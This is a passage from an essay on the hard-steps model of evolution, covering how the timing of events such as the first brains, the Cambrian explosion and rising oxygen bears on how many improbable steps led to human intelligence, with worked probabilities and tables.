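*n*! *t*^(*k*−1) (*T* − *t*)^(*n*−*k*) / ((*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)! *T*ⁿ).

The expected waits don't appear in this formula either, so we can use it without knowing how hard any step was. Watson (2008) likewise extended Carter's earlier model to obtain a distribution for each step.

The gaps are equal only on average, so a single history can look very uneven and still fit the model. With seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap is about 690 million years and the standard deviation is about 610 million. Any particular gap has a 12% chance of being shorter than 100 million years.

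### Picking five locks in an hour

Hanson illustrates the result with the example of a person who has one hour to open five locks by trying combinations. The locks have one to five dials, each with ten numbers, and every extra dial makes a lock ten times harder. Only about one attempt in 10,000 opens all five locks in time. Hanson calculates how long each lock takes in the attempts that succeed.

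| Lock | Usual expected time | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | – | 14 minutes |

The one-dial lock takes almost its usual time, and the two-dial lock takes somewhat less than its usual time. The four-dial and five-dial locks take equally long, even though the five-dial lock is ten times harder. The three-dial lock is on the border between easy and hard because its expected time is exactly an hour. Its average is slightly below that of the harder locks.

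Someone who saw only the successful attempts could tell from their timing that the one-dial and two-dial locks were easy, but could not tell a four-dial lock from one with five dials, or even fifty. The time left at the end is also evidence, because when there are hard locks, it tends to be about as long as each of them took.

### Seven hard steps on Earth

The same formulas apply to Earth once we choose the numbers. Suppose that Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and will remain so for another 1.1 billion, which gives a habitable window of 5.5 billion years. Suppose also that human-level intelligence needed seven hard steps and that the last was complete only recently. Among planets that complete all seven in time, the share that do so within 4.4 billion years is

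(4.4/5.5)⁷ = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

So Earth would be among the fastest 21% of successful planets. On average, these planets would complete their seventh step after 4.8 billion years, about 400 million years later than Earth did. Earth's timing is a little early for seven steps, but not surprisingly so.

This is a weak test, because other numbers of steps fit too. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would evolve intelligence at least as quickly as Earth did, while with twenty, only about 1% would. The date of our arrival is therefore evidence against a very large number of hard steps, but it doesn't show how hard each step was. Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years.

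### What a short wait can still show

In the model, we can't tell a hard step from an even harder one by the time it took. Proponents of premise 2 could accept this and reply that the time is still evidence of whether a step was easy or hard, because an easy step will usually happen early, while a hard step is about as likely to happen late as early.

To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that animals have 1.6 billion years on Earth and that brains appeared within the first 100 million. If brains were a hard step and no other hard step came after them, they were about equally likely to appear at any time in that period, so the chance of their appearing in the first 100 million years is about 6%. If brains were an easy step with an expected wait of 100 million years, the chance is 63%. The early date is therefore about ten times as probable if brains were an easy step as if they were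 a hard one.

The evidence is weaker if another hard step had to follow, such as the one from animal-level to human-level intelligence. Both steps then have to fit into the available time, so a hard first step tends to come earlier. The chance of brains appearing in the first 100 million years rises from 6% to 12%, and the factor of ten falls to about five.

| Brains appeared within | How much this favours an easy step if no hard step followed | How much this favours an easy step if one hard step followed |
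|---|---|---|
| 20 million years | about 50 times | about 26 times |
| 100 million years | about 10 times | about 5 times |
| 500 million years | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |

In each row, we set the easy step's expected wait to the time shown, which favors the easy hypothesis because we chose that wait after seeing the date. Someone with only a vague idea of how long an easy step should take would get smaller factors. The calculation also treats our existence as given, an approach that philosophers dispute.

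Premise 2 is therefore partly right. A wait of 20 million years would be substantial evidence that a step was easy, and a wait of 500 million years would be almost no evidence. The first brains could fall near the top or the middle of this range, depending on when animals originated. The evidence that a squirrel's level of ability was easy to evolve may be much weaker, because that level may have evolved much later.

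We also need to combine these factors with what we thought before looking at the dates. If someone had other grounds for thinking it 95% likely that brains were a hard step, a factor of ten would reduce that to about 66%. They would still think brains were probably a hard step.

### Why the Cambrian explosion was not a burst of hard steps

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) also argues that hard steps are unlikely to cluster in a period as short as the Cambrian explosion, because they should be roughly evenly spaced.

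With seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that at least two fall in one particular span of 20 million years is about 0.03%. This figure somewhat overstates how surprising such a cluster would be, because we noticed the Cambrian explosion after seeing the fossils, and a cluster at another date would have attracted attention too. The chance that two of the seven steps fall within 20 million years of each other anywhere in that history is 14%, so a close pair is not very surprising. The chance that three steps fall within 20 million years of each other is only about 0.1%.

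Many new features appeared at nearly the same time in the Cambrian, including shells, complex eyes and most of the major body plans. If each had been a hard step, it would be a big coincidence for them to appear together. It's far more plausible that most of them were easy once something else was in place. This supports part of Patel's account, in which evolution progressed quickly after a barrier lifted.

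Brains may still have been hard to evolve. One Cambrian innovation could have been a hard step that made the others easy, and the brain is a candidate. Better brains make eyes, limbs and jaws more useful, which would have intensified the competition between predators and prey. The hard step could also have come before the explosion, for example in the genes that control how an embryo develops.

This last possibility is a problem for any use of fossil dates. Hanson points out that a hard step may take place in a population too small to leave fossils and have visible effects only after the environment changes. He treats the Cambrian explosion as such a case, in which a biological step created the potential for widespread multicellular life, but this potential was realized only after an environmental event. He notes that the explosion coincided with the breakup of a supercontinent and the end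 of a very severe ice age.

If he is right, the fossils date the environmental event and give only a latest possible date for the biological step. Two biological steps hundreds of millions of years apart could seem simultaneous if the same event allowed both to take effect. The argument against clustering applies to the true dates of the steps, which palaeontologists and users of molecular clocks dispute for early animals.

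### Rates that change and paths that branch

A constant chance per year and a single path of steps leading to humans are both crude descriptions of evolution. David Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, examined whether the results depend on these simplifications. Hanson's blog post *New Hard Steps Results* summarises Aldous's findings.

The chance of success can vary over time as long as it is nearly constant over the period that matters. Aldous also considered steps whose chance of success starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time since the previous step. This might describe a trait that becomes easier to evolve as useful genetic variation accumulates. If all the hard steps are like this, they still take equally long on average, even if some are much harder than others.

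If the chance of success grows over time at every step, the time left at the end is on average only half as long as one step. With seven such steps in 5.5 billion years, each takes about 730 million years, and about 370 million are left over. If some steps have a constant chance and others a growing one, the steps with a growing chance take twice as long on average. The equal spacing therefore holds when hard steps differ in difficulty, but not when the chance of success changes over time differently from step to step.

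In his 2007 paper, Carter argues that allowing the rates to change would hardly be worth the effort because the dates scatter so widely. This is reasonable for gradual changes but less convincing for abrupt ones, such as when a step is impossible until there is enough oxygen and then becomes easy.

Another objection is that evolution could have reached intelligence by many routes, and we are describing only the one it took. Aldous (2012), in *The great filter, branching histories and unlikely events*, gives a mathematical argument that this objection "has no force". In his model, history is a tree. Several processes compete at each fork, and the first to succeed determines which branch life follows. The branches can differ in difficulty by any amount.

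Having many possible routes to intelligence need not change the typical timetable. If there are a hundred routes and each requires three hard steps, civilisations are up to a hundred times more common than with one route. But each successful planet still followed one route, and the three steps along it are spread out just as they would be if it were the only one.

Aldous did not think this proved that the whole approach works. He calls the theory behind it "highly speculative" and, according to Hanson's summary, warns against relying too much on simple models.

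### What the results assume

The equal spacing of hard steps depends on several assumptions, and some of them may be false for Earth.

- Failing at a step today must not reduce the chance of success tomorrow. This is untrue of try-once steps. Hanson's post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* suggests the genetic code as a possible example, because life with the wrong code might have become too well established for a better kind to replace it. Such steps can occur at any time and need not be evenly spaced.
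- The expected wait for each hard step must be well above the time available. The three-dial lock shows that steps near the border behave slightly differently.
- The length of the habitable window must not depend on when the steps happen. It need not be fixed in advance, since Hanson found similar results when the window closes at a random time. Where a delay uses up part of the window, Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, applies the model to the remainder.
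- Observers must appear soon after the last hard step. If a long series of easy steps followed it, today's date would be a poor estimate of when the hard steps ended.
- Earth must be a typical example of the planets where all the steps succeeded.
- Nothing may undo a completed step or permanently block the next one. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, find that critical steps can be rapid or clustered when catastrophes reverse them or evolution runs into dead ends.

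Dead ends are especially important for premise 2 because they allow a step to be both quick and extremely improbable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, for example, that an early nervous system might shut out its rivals. Suppose the only kind that can develop into a human-level brain would take 100 billion years to evolve on average, while an inferior kind would take 50 million. The better kind then has to evolve first, which happens on only about one planet in 2,000. On those planets, it takes 50 million years on average, just as an easy step might.

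## How many hard steps there were, and whether any fell in the last 600 million years

The earlier examples used seven hard steps only as an illustration. The real number matters for Patel's argument because if there were only a handful in more than four billion years, they could easily have all happened before animals appeared, except for a last one that led to humans. In that case, the first brains were an easy step.

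### Counting steps from the time left

On successful planets, the average wait for each hard step equals the average time left after the last one. We can therefore get a rough count by dividing the time that has passed by the time that remains:

*n* ≈ time elapsed / time left.

If Earth became habitable 4.5 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another 1.0 billion years, the estimated number of hard steps is 4.5. The estimate falls to 2.4 if 1.9 billion years remain, and to about 1 if 5 billion years remain, as Carter assumed in 1983.

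Most later authors thought about a billion years remained, so they arrived at higher counts. Carter raised his own estimate in 2007 to five, or six if life began on Mars and then reached Earth. *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (Watson, 2008) put the number below ten, with four as the best guess. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (Lingam and Loeb, 2018) settled on five. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) brought the count back down to two or three, because its climate model gives land plants up to 1.86 billion more years.

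We could also use gaps other than the time left. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of hard steps from two gaps. They got 3.9 from the 1.1 billion years they think remain, and 12.5 from the roughly 0.4 billion years between the first habitable conditions and the first life. They suggest a middle estimate of at least six, and they put the range in earlier work at roughly three to nine. The threefold difference between their two results isn't surprising, since any single gap can be far from the average.

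Other researchers started from biology and listed the innovations that looked hard. According to Mills and colleagues, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler did this in 1986 and found ten hard steps. Each had to have happened only once, depend on many genes, and be essential for an intelligent species. The planetary scientist Chris McKay listed eight in 1996.

| Source | Hard steps | Candidates before animals | Candidates from the first animals onwards |
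|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | 1–2 | Genetic code | Last major advance in the human brain |
| Barrow and Tipler, 1986 | 10 | Origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells and others | Precursor of the eye, chordates, internal skeleton, humans |
| McKay, 1996 | 8 | Origin of life, photosynthesis, lasting oxygen | Complex multicellular life, life on land, animal intelligence, humans |
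| Carter, 2007 | 5 or 6 | Origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, eukaryotic cells, sex | Large animals, humans |
| Watson, 2008 | 4 | Bacteria, eukaryotic cells | Specialised cells, language |
| Lingam and Loeb, 2018 | 5 | Origin of life, photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells | Complex multicellular life, humans |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2021 | 4 (assumed) | Origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sex | Human intelligence and language |
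| Hanson and colleagues, 2021 | 3–9 | None named | None named |
| Graham and colleagues, 2024 | 2–3 | None named | None named |

The lists overlap a good deal, but they were not compiled independently. Watson's four come from a longer list of seven difficult transitions, which according to Nautilus includes the first chromosomes and the genetic code. Lingam and Loeb point out that the earliest of these seven happened too close together for all to be hard.

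The dates support the five-step lists less than they appear to. For one list, which replaces photosynthesis with the origin of plant chloroplasts, Lingam and Loeb calculate that each step had between a 37% and an 80% chance of being complete by its actual date, so none was surprisingly early or late. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion (one standard deviation). The model predicts less regular spacing, since five random dates in 5.5 billion years would typically have gaps that vary by about 0.8 billion. The candidates are probably more regular because researchers chose them partly for their spacing. Lingam and Loeb say they built their other list by looking for important transitions about 0.9 billion years apart.

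The time left is also weak evidence about the number of hard steps. If 1.0 billion years remain after the 4.5 billion already gone, five hard steps fit best, but our date of arrival is only 2.2 times as probable with five steps as with one. Any number from three to eight fits nearly as well as five. If 1.9 billion years remain, three steps fit best, but our date of arrival is only 18% less probable with five.

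### How long Earth will stay habitable

As the Sun brightens, Earth will warm, and rocks will react faster with carbon dioxide dissolved in rain. These reactions remove carbon dioxide from the air, which slows the warming but leaves less for photosynthesis. Land plants will eventually starve or overheat, and the animals that depend on them will die out too.

In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that in only 100 million years the air would contain too little carbon dioxide for plants, which they assumed need at least 150 parts per million (ppm). Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million years in 1992 by including plants such as maize, which can use much lower concentrations. Most estimates over the next three decades fell between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years.

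Graham and colleagues obtained longer lifetimes for two reasons. Recent data suggest that warming speeds up the weathering of rock less than earlier modellers assumed, so carbon dioxide may fall more slowly. Graham's team also assumed hardier plants, which could survive at 2.9 ppm of carbon dioxide and at temperatures up to 65 °C. Earlier studies usually set the limits at 10 ppm and 50 °C. The 65 °C limit comes from a grass that grows near hot springs. It stayed healthy when its roots were exposed to that temperature for ten hours at a time over a period of weeks, but only with the help of a fungus that carried a virus.

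*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) also reports 1.86 billion years as its default result. If rocks on the seafloor remove a lot of carbon dioxide as well, the figure drops by nearly 300 million years. Random changes in volcanic activity shorten it by 100 million years at most.

The newest estimates come from Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. Using a three-dimensional climate model, they found that the simpler models in earlier studies had overestimated how much a brighter Sun would warm the planet. Their estimates depend on which limit ends plant life. The table shows how many hard steps each estimate implies if Earth has been habitable for 4.5 billion years.

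| Estimate | Years left | Implied hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 billion | 45 |
| Carter, 1983 (lifetime of the Sun) | 5 billion | 0.9 |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 billion | 5 |
| Graham and colleagues, longest estimate | 1.86 billion | 2.4 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, carbon dioxide below 10 ppm | 1.35 billion | 3.3 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, too hot for most land plants (50 °C) | 1.68 billion | 2.7 |
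| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, carbon dioxide below 1 ppm | 1.84 billion | 2.4 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, too hot for all land plants (65 °C) | 1.87 billion | 2.4 |

All these rows use the same history of life. The count falls from 45 to about 2 because they use different assumptions about sunlight, rock and the hardiness of plants.

The longest lifetimes probably overstate how long a species could still evolve human-level intelligence, which is what matters here. A planet where a few grasses survive at 65 °C may have no large-brained animals left. Lingam and Loeb suggest that heat-loving microbes might last another two billion years, but that complex organisms could last closer to one billion. Mills and colleagues also cite a prediction that oxygen will decline and that the major groups of organisms will die out in reverse order of appearance, starting with humans. Five hard steps is therefore still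 a reasonable working number, but two or three would be just as reasonable.

### Estimating how hard the steps were

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose up to four transitions and estimated the expected wait for each, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and estimating their number.

They started with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before looking at the dates. It gave equal weight to every tenfold range of expected waits for a transition, from about five minutes to 10^19 years. They then calculated how well each combination of waits predicted the dates on Earth. To correct for observer selection, they divided the result by the probability that all the transitions would happen before the planet became uninhabitable.

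In the main example, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for a total of 5.2 billion years. Life appeared by 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion, sex by 1.2 billion, and human intelligence roughly now. The table gives the probability that the transitions are easy enough for an Earth-like planet to have a given chance of completing them.

| Transitions included | Success on more than 1% of planets: before and after using the dates | Success on more than one planet in 10^12: before and after |
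|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% |

The dates are strong evidence against short expected waits, but they fit long waits and even longer ones about equally well. Any estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends largely on the longest wait the prior allows.

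Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by lowering the longest expected wait they allowed. With three transitions, they had to exclude expected waits above about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that more than one planet in ten succeeds. They consider such a low limit unrealistic, but that is a judgement about biology, and someone who knew of a plausible mechanism for each transition could reasonably disagree.

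They also tested the assumption that the chance of each transition stays constant. In one version, land vertebrates could evolve only after oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and human intelligence only after land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. Short waits became more probable, but the probability that fewer than one planet in 10^12 succeeds was still over 60%. The result would change much more if a transition had happened twice, because a second origin would make extremely long waits very unlikely. Multicellular life, for instance, seems to have evolved independently more than 40 times.

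None of this shows that brains were hard to evolve. In the four-transition version, the last wait runs from the origin of sex 1.2 billion years ago to the appearance of humans. The first animals, the first brains and human language all fall within it, and any of them could have been the hard part.

### Hard steps among the animals

Suppose that there were five hard steps, that the last was complete only recently, and that Earth has been habitable for 4.5 billion years. In the model, the other four dates are then random, each equally likely to fall anywhere in those 4.5 billion years. The chance that a particular one falls before the last 600 million years is 3.9/4.5, or about 87%. For all four to do so, the chance is

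(3.9/4.5)⁴ ≈ 56%.

The chance that exactly one falls within the last 600 million years is

4 × (0.6/4.5) × (3.9/4.5)³ ≈ 35%.

That leaves about 9% for two or more. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps.

| Hard steps in total | None in the last 600 million years, besides the final one | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 13% | – |
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
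| 5 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 7 | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 38% | 34% |

If there were five hard steps or fewer, the animal period more likely than not contained no hard step before the final one. This supports premise 2 slightly, but 56% is not the probability that brains were easy to evolve, because the calculation uses no information about brains. If one hard step did fall in this period, it could have been something else, such as the origin of animals. The calculation also assumes that humans or their recent ancestors completed the final step, which is open to dispute.

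We can get a firmer limit by treating the animal period as a separate window. Suppose that it opened 600 million years ago and has another billion years to run, and that *k* hard steps had to happen within it, including the last. The chance that a successful planet would finish them all as early as Earth did is then

(0.6/1.6)^*k*.

This chance is 38% for one step, 14% for two, 5% for three and less than 1% for five. A longer future lowers the limit, so with 1.9 billion years left, the chance for two steps falls to 6%.

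The animal period therefore probably contained no more than two or three hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom use a similar argument against the idea that human intelligence required hundreds or thousands of successive, very lucky changes. If there had been a hundred hard steps since the first animals, we would expect only about 16 million years to remain in the window. The argument limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty.

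### Whether the explosion was a step at all

The lists of candidate hard steps contain few innovations between the first animals and humans. Only Barrow and Tipler, and McKay, propose any, and theirs are not very convincing. Chordates (vertebrates and their closest relatives) and internal skeletons were necessary for humans, but octopuses are intelligent without being chordates or having internal skeletons. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so a precursor of the eye is unlikely to be a hard step unless it evolved much less often than eyes did.

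McKay's "animal intelligence", the candidate closest to what Patel had in mind, appears in only one of the eight lists that Mills and colleagues compiled. This is some evidence that people who looked for hard steps didn't think it was one, though most of them were not biologists.

The origin of animals is a more popular candidate for a hard step, but it may have happened more than 600 million years ago. Carter dates it to about 600 million years ago, and Lingam and Loeb date complex multicellular life to about 800 million years ago. Competing molecular-clock dates for the first animals cover almost the same range.

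Whether the origin of animals was a hard step is also debatable. Mills and colleagues point out that at least four other living groups of eukaryotes evolved comparably complex bodies. Animals are unusual in that their cells can swallow other cells, which land plants and fungi can't do because their cells have walls. Mills and colleagues suggest that animals may be the only complex group with this ability because they filled the available niches quickly, or because similar groups died out. If so, the lack of other living examples is only weak evidence that animals were hard to evolve.

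None of the eight lists includes the Cambrian explosion. A step is a single innovation, whereas the explosion was many changes in many lineages, and most of those changes had no direct part in our ancestry. Human evolution did not require trilobites to evolve armour, for example, except perhaps because trilobites competed with our ancestors or were eaten by them.

### What a fast start proves

The timing argument suits the first brains better than the Cambrian explosion because brains were a single innovation in our own ancestry. We can repeat the earlier calculation, assuming that brains appeared within 50 million years of when conditions first allowed them, again out of a total of 1.6 billion years.

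| Hypothesis | Chance of brains within the first 50 million years |
|---|---|
| Easy step with an expected wait of 50 million years | 63% |
| Hard step, with no hard step after it | 3% |
| Hard step, with one hard step after it | 6% |

The early date is therefore about 20 times as probable if brains were easy to evolve as if they were the only hard step in this period, and about 10 times as probable if they were the first of two. That is substantial evidence, but the prior of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives so much weight to extremely long expected waits that it doesn't settle the question. Under that prior, a wait of 50 million years would make it about 58% likely that brains were an easy step, here meaning one with an expected wait below 1.6 billion years. If another hard step had to follow, the probability would be about 43%.

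The larger problem is deciding when the window opened. If we date it from the first animal fossils, the wait will almost automatically look short, because animals with brains followed soon after. But conditions may have been suitable for much longer without animals evolving, in which case we would be leaving out most of the wait.

Suppose the window opened 200 million years earlier, so that brains took 250 million years. An easy step with an expected wait of 50 million years would take at least that long less than 1% of the time. We could still call brains easy by raising the expected wait to 250 million years, but the evidence for an easy step would be much weaker. The factor of 20 would fall to about 5, and the factor of 10 to about 2.

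A shift of 200 million years is no larger than the disagreement about when animals originated. To get the larger factors, we need to date the opening of the window without relying on when animals or brains appeared, for example from a chemical record of when the sea first held enough oxygen for them.

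## Whether rising oxygen set the timetable

A chemical record of oxygen might explain both when brains could evolve and why so much of Earth's history passed before any did. Carter could think of no particular reason why evolution should have taken so long. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of one, which is that the air held too little oxygen for a human to breathe for most of Earth's history.

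One proposal is that there may have been no hard steps. In this model, each major innovation could not arise or persist until the environment allowed it, and humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for them late.

### Four kinds of step

Hanson responded to an early version of this proposal by sorting the events on the way to a civilisation into four kinds.

| Kind | What has to happen | Possible example |
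|---|---|---|
| Enabling step | Some condition has to change first | Oxygen passes the level that animals need |
| Delay | A process has to run for a roughly fixed time | Iron and volcanic gases use up oxygen until they can no longer absorb it all |
| Try-try step | Evolution searches at a constant rate until it finds a rare solution | Two simple microbes merge into the first eukaryotic cell |
| Try-once step | A planet or its life settles into one state for good, and it may be the wrong one | A planet forms with a certain mass and chemistry |

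A hard step is a try-try step whose expected wait is longer than the time available. Carter's model and that of Mills and colleagues use much the same dates but explain the gaps between them differently. In Carter's model, a step was possible throughout a long gap, but repeated trials failed. In the model of Mills and colleagues, the step was impossible for most of the gap and happened fairly easily once conditions changed.

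If we could start a thousand Earths from the same initial state, then on the oxygen account most of them would have a civilisation after roughly 4.5 billion years, whereas on Carter's account nearly all of them would become uninhabitable before one evolved. On either account, any civilisation that did evolve would have arrived late, so we can't tell from our own late arrival which account is right.

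### How much oxygen, and when

Mills and colleagues match the amount of oxygen each innovation needs to the date when the air first held that much. The minimum for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. Researchers have estimated the minimum for animals from the physiology of living species, theory and experiments. The figures for eukaryotic cells come from two oxygen-using processes that the common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably already had.

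| Innovation | Oxygen needed (share of present level) | Requirement met from | Innovation appeared | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4% | 2.4–2.2 Ga | 1.9–1.6 Ga | 300–800 million years |
| Animals | 0.1–1% | Disputed | 800–590 Ma | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | 420–400 Ma | at least 200,000 years ago | about 400 million years |
| Industry that burns fuel in open air | about 88% | 420–400 Ma | last few centuries | about 400 million years |

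Oxygen may have briefly reached the minimum humans need earlier, but it seems to have stayed above that level only since 420–400 Ma. So people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% or so of its history. This is a strong reply to Carter, who assumed Earth was equally suitable throughout.

Rising oxygen still leaves a lot of time unexplained. Low oxygen is a good reason why no humans lived a billion years ago, but not why none lived 300 million years ago. Before humans could appear, evolution also had to produce land vertebrates, mammals and primates, and the oxygen thresholds don't show whether any part of that was hard.

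Oxygen can't explain the timing of the earliest candidate steps either, because life and oxygen-releasing photosynthesis both began without it. Mills and colleagues suggest that this kind of photosynthesis may have evolved only after the sea cooled. The bacteria responsible can't grow above about 73 °C, and some chemical evidence indicates that the early ocean was hotter than 70 °C. But many climate models put it between 0 and 40 °C, in which case something else must have caused the delay, such as a shortage of land or fresh water.

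Geologists can date the rise of oxygen without animal fossils. Wang and Li (2026), in *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, rely mainly on sulfate, a compound of sulfur and oxygen. Reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas with slightly less of the isotope oxygen-17 than expected. When minerals containing sulfur weather on land, some of that oxygen ends up in sulfate, which rivers carry to the sea, so old sulfate deposits preserve some oxygen from the air of their time.

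On this evidence, oxygen rose in at least three stages, at 2.4–2.1 Ga, 1.3–1.0 Ga and 440–410 Ma. It stayed at about 0.1–1% of the present level for much of the time between 2.0 and 1.4 Ga, and had passed 1% by 1.0 Ga. Charcoal is separate evidence for the last stage, because it shows that wildfires, which need about 75% of the present oxygen level, were burning by about 420 Ma. But oxygen levels are poorly known between 1.0 Ga and 440 Ma, the period when animals and brains evolved.

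### Whether low oxygen held animals back

The air may have held enough oxygen for animals more than a billion years before they appeared if they need only 0.1% of today's level, but not until much closer to their origin if they need 1% or more. Mills and colleagues call the level needed for animals to evolve "essentially unknown", because the amount that keeps a living animal alive may not have been enough for the first ones to evolve.

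*Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* rejects rising oxygen as the cause of the first animals, because it places the major rise after the Cambrian explosion, nearly 200 million years too late. *Oxygen regulation in the earliest animals* dates sponges to 800–750 Ma, when the air may have held between 1% and 20% of today's oxygen. These dates are evidence against the idea that animals needed nearly modern oxygen levels, but they don't rule out a threshold of 1% of today's level.

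More oxygen may even have kept early bodies small. Mills and colleagues describe an experiment on yeast that grows in clusters, a simple model of a many-celled body. The clusters evolved to be much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed near their original size with 27%. *Oxygen-binding proteins aid oxygen diffusion to enhance fitness of a yeast model* relates this effect to how poorly oxygen spreads into a large cluster. When there is a little oxygen, cells that can reach it grow faster, so cells buried inside a large body are at a disadvantage. The result may not apply to animals, because their single-celled ancestors, unlike yeast, probably had whip-like tails that could drive fresh water past a colony.

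The best recent evidence about the Cambrian itself comes from Siberia, where geologists have found over a third of all known early Cambrian animals with skeletons. In *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation*, Alexander, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2025) measured iron, iodine and several rare metals in rocks from three sites, dated to about 527–519 Ma. The shallow seas there were mostly low in oxygen even when full of animals, including some of the first trilobites.

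Oxygen rose modestly a few times, and each time animals spread into more habitats and the number of species grew. But Alexander and colleagues distinguish this growth from the origin of new groups. Trilobites, for example, may have existed for millions of years before they left body fossils and diversified. More oxygen would have let existing animals live in more places, but it would not have produced a head or a nervous system.

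*Earth's magnetic field and its relationship to the origin of life* links oxygen to an earlier event, the spread of large Ediacaran animals from about 575 Ma. Earth's magnetic field was extremely weak during this period, and the paper proposes that this helped oxygen build up. Even this proposal concerns large animals rather than the first animals, and the paper accepts genetic evidence that the animal kingdom had begun to branch before the Ediacaran.

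Together, these findings make it doubtful that a single rise in oxygen set off the evolution of animals. Low oxygen may still have kept animals small, slow or confined to a few places for a long time, and a small, slow animal has less use for a brain.

### How an easy step can look unique

Innovations that seem to have happened only once are hard to explain on the oxygen account. If an environmental change removes a barrier, we would expect several lineages to take advantage of it. Yet all living eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, and so do all animals. Barrow and Tipler took such uniqueness as a sign of a hard step. Mills and colleagues offer three ways an innovation could look unique without being improbable.

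The first is that other lineages made the same innovation and died out. They cite the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who in 2006 compared innovations that seem unique with innovations known to have evolved repeatedly. The seemingly unique ones were significantly more likely to be older than the Cambrian. He also looked at recent groups that had independently evolved the same feature, such as the shell tooth that some sea snails use to attack prey. Among the groups with a fossil record, 50–75% contained five species or fewer, so few that the group could easily disappear without a trace.

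A living example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium 140–90 million years ago and turned it into something like a chloroplast. Biologists had generally thought this happened only once, more than a billion years ago, in an ancestor of algae and plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived a billion years ago and gone extinct, nobody would know about the second origin.

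Budd and Mann's earlier example suggests how strong this effect could be. At their rates, 2.1% of new groups last 500 million years. Suppose that an innovation evolved ten times, that each lineage had this chance of surviving, and that the extinct ones left no recognisable fossils. If at least one survived, there is a 91% chance that exactly one did. Biologists would then probably count one origin instead of ten.

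The second explanation is incumbency, in which the first lineage to acquire a trait takes the available niches and blocks other lineages from evolving it later. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, studied this for the use of light as a source of energy, which evolved twice. One system uses chlorophyll and needs large protein complexes, but it gets a lot of energy from each particle of light. The other uses a small protein that takes few resources to make and contains retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A, but it gets less energy from each particle.

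In Burnetti and colleagues' model, the chlorophyll system does better below about 5% of full tropical sunlight, and the retinal system does better above it. A new system would start out inefficient and be outcompeted by one of them at every brightness. They suggest that the retinal system came first and that chlorophyll could still become established because it also let cells build organic matter from carbon dioxide, which the retinal system can't do.

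In the third case, an innovation destroys the conditions it arose in. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started. Once photosynthesis had added oxygen to the air, life could continue but would have been very unlikely to start again.

These explanations weaken the argument from uniqueness, but they aren't evidence that the innovations were easy. If the first lineage blocks all the others, we will see one origin whether the expected wait was a million years or a trillion. We also have to make the case for each innovation separately. Mills and colleagues cite two biologists who think it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of living eukaryotes simply outcompeted every similar cell. A second known origin is much better evidence that an innovation was easy, because extinction and incumbency can only reduce the number of origins we see.

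### The coincidence that remains

Hanson grants that any particular step might have waited for oxygen or some other slow process, but he objects that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, later revolutions came at roughly similar intervals, and about a billion habitable years remain. Hard steps would tend to produce such a pattern. Without them, he thinks, the match between the intervals and the time left would be a remarkable coincidence.

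The regular intervals are weak evidence, since researchers chose the candidate steps partly for their spacing. The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is harder to dismiss. Carter asked why evolution should take about as long as the Sun can support life on Earth. If evolution had to wait for oxygen, we can still ask why oxygen should take that long to build up.

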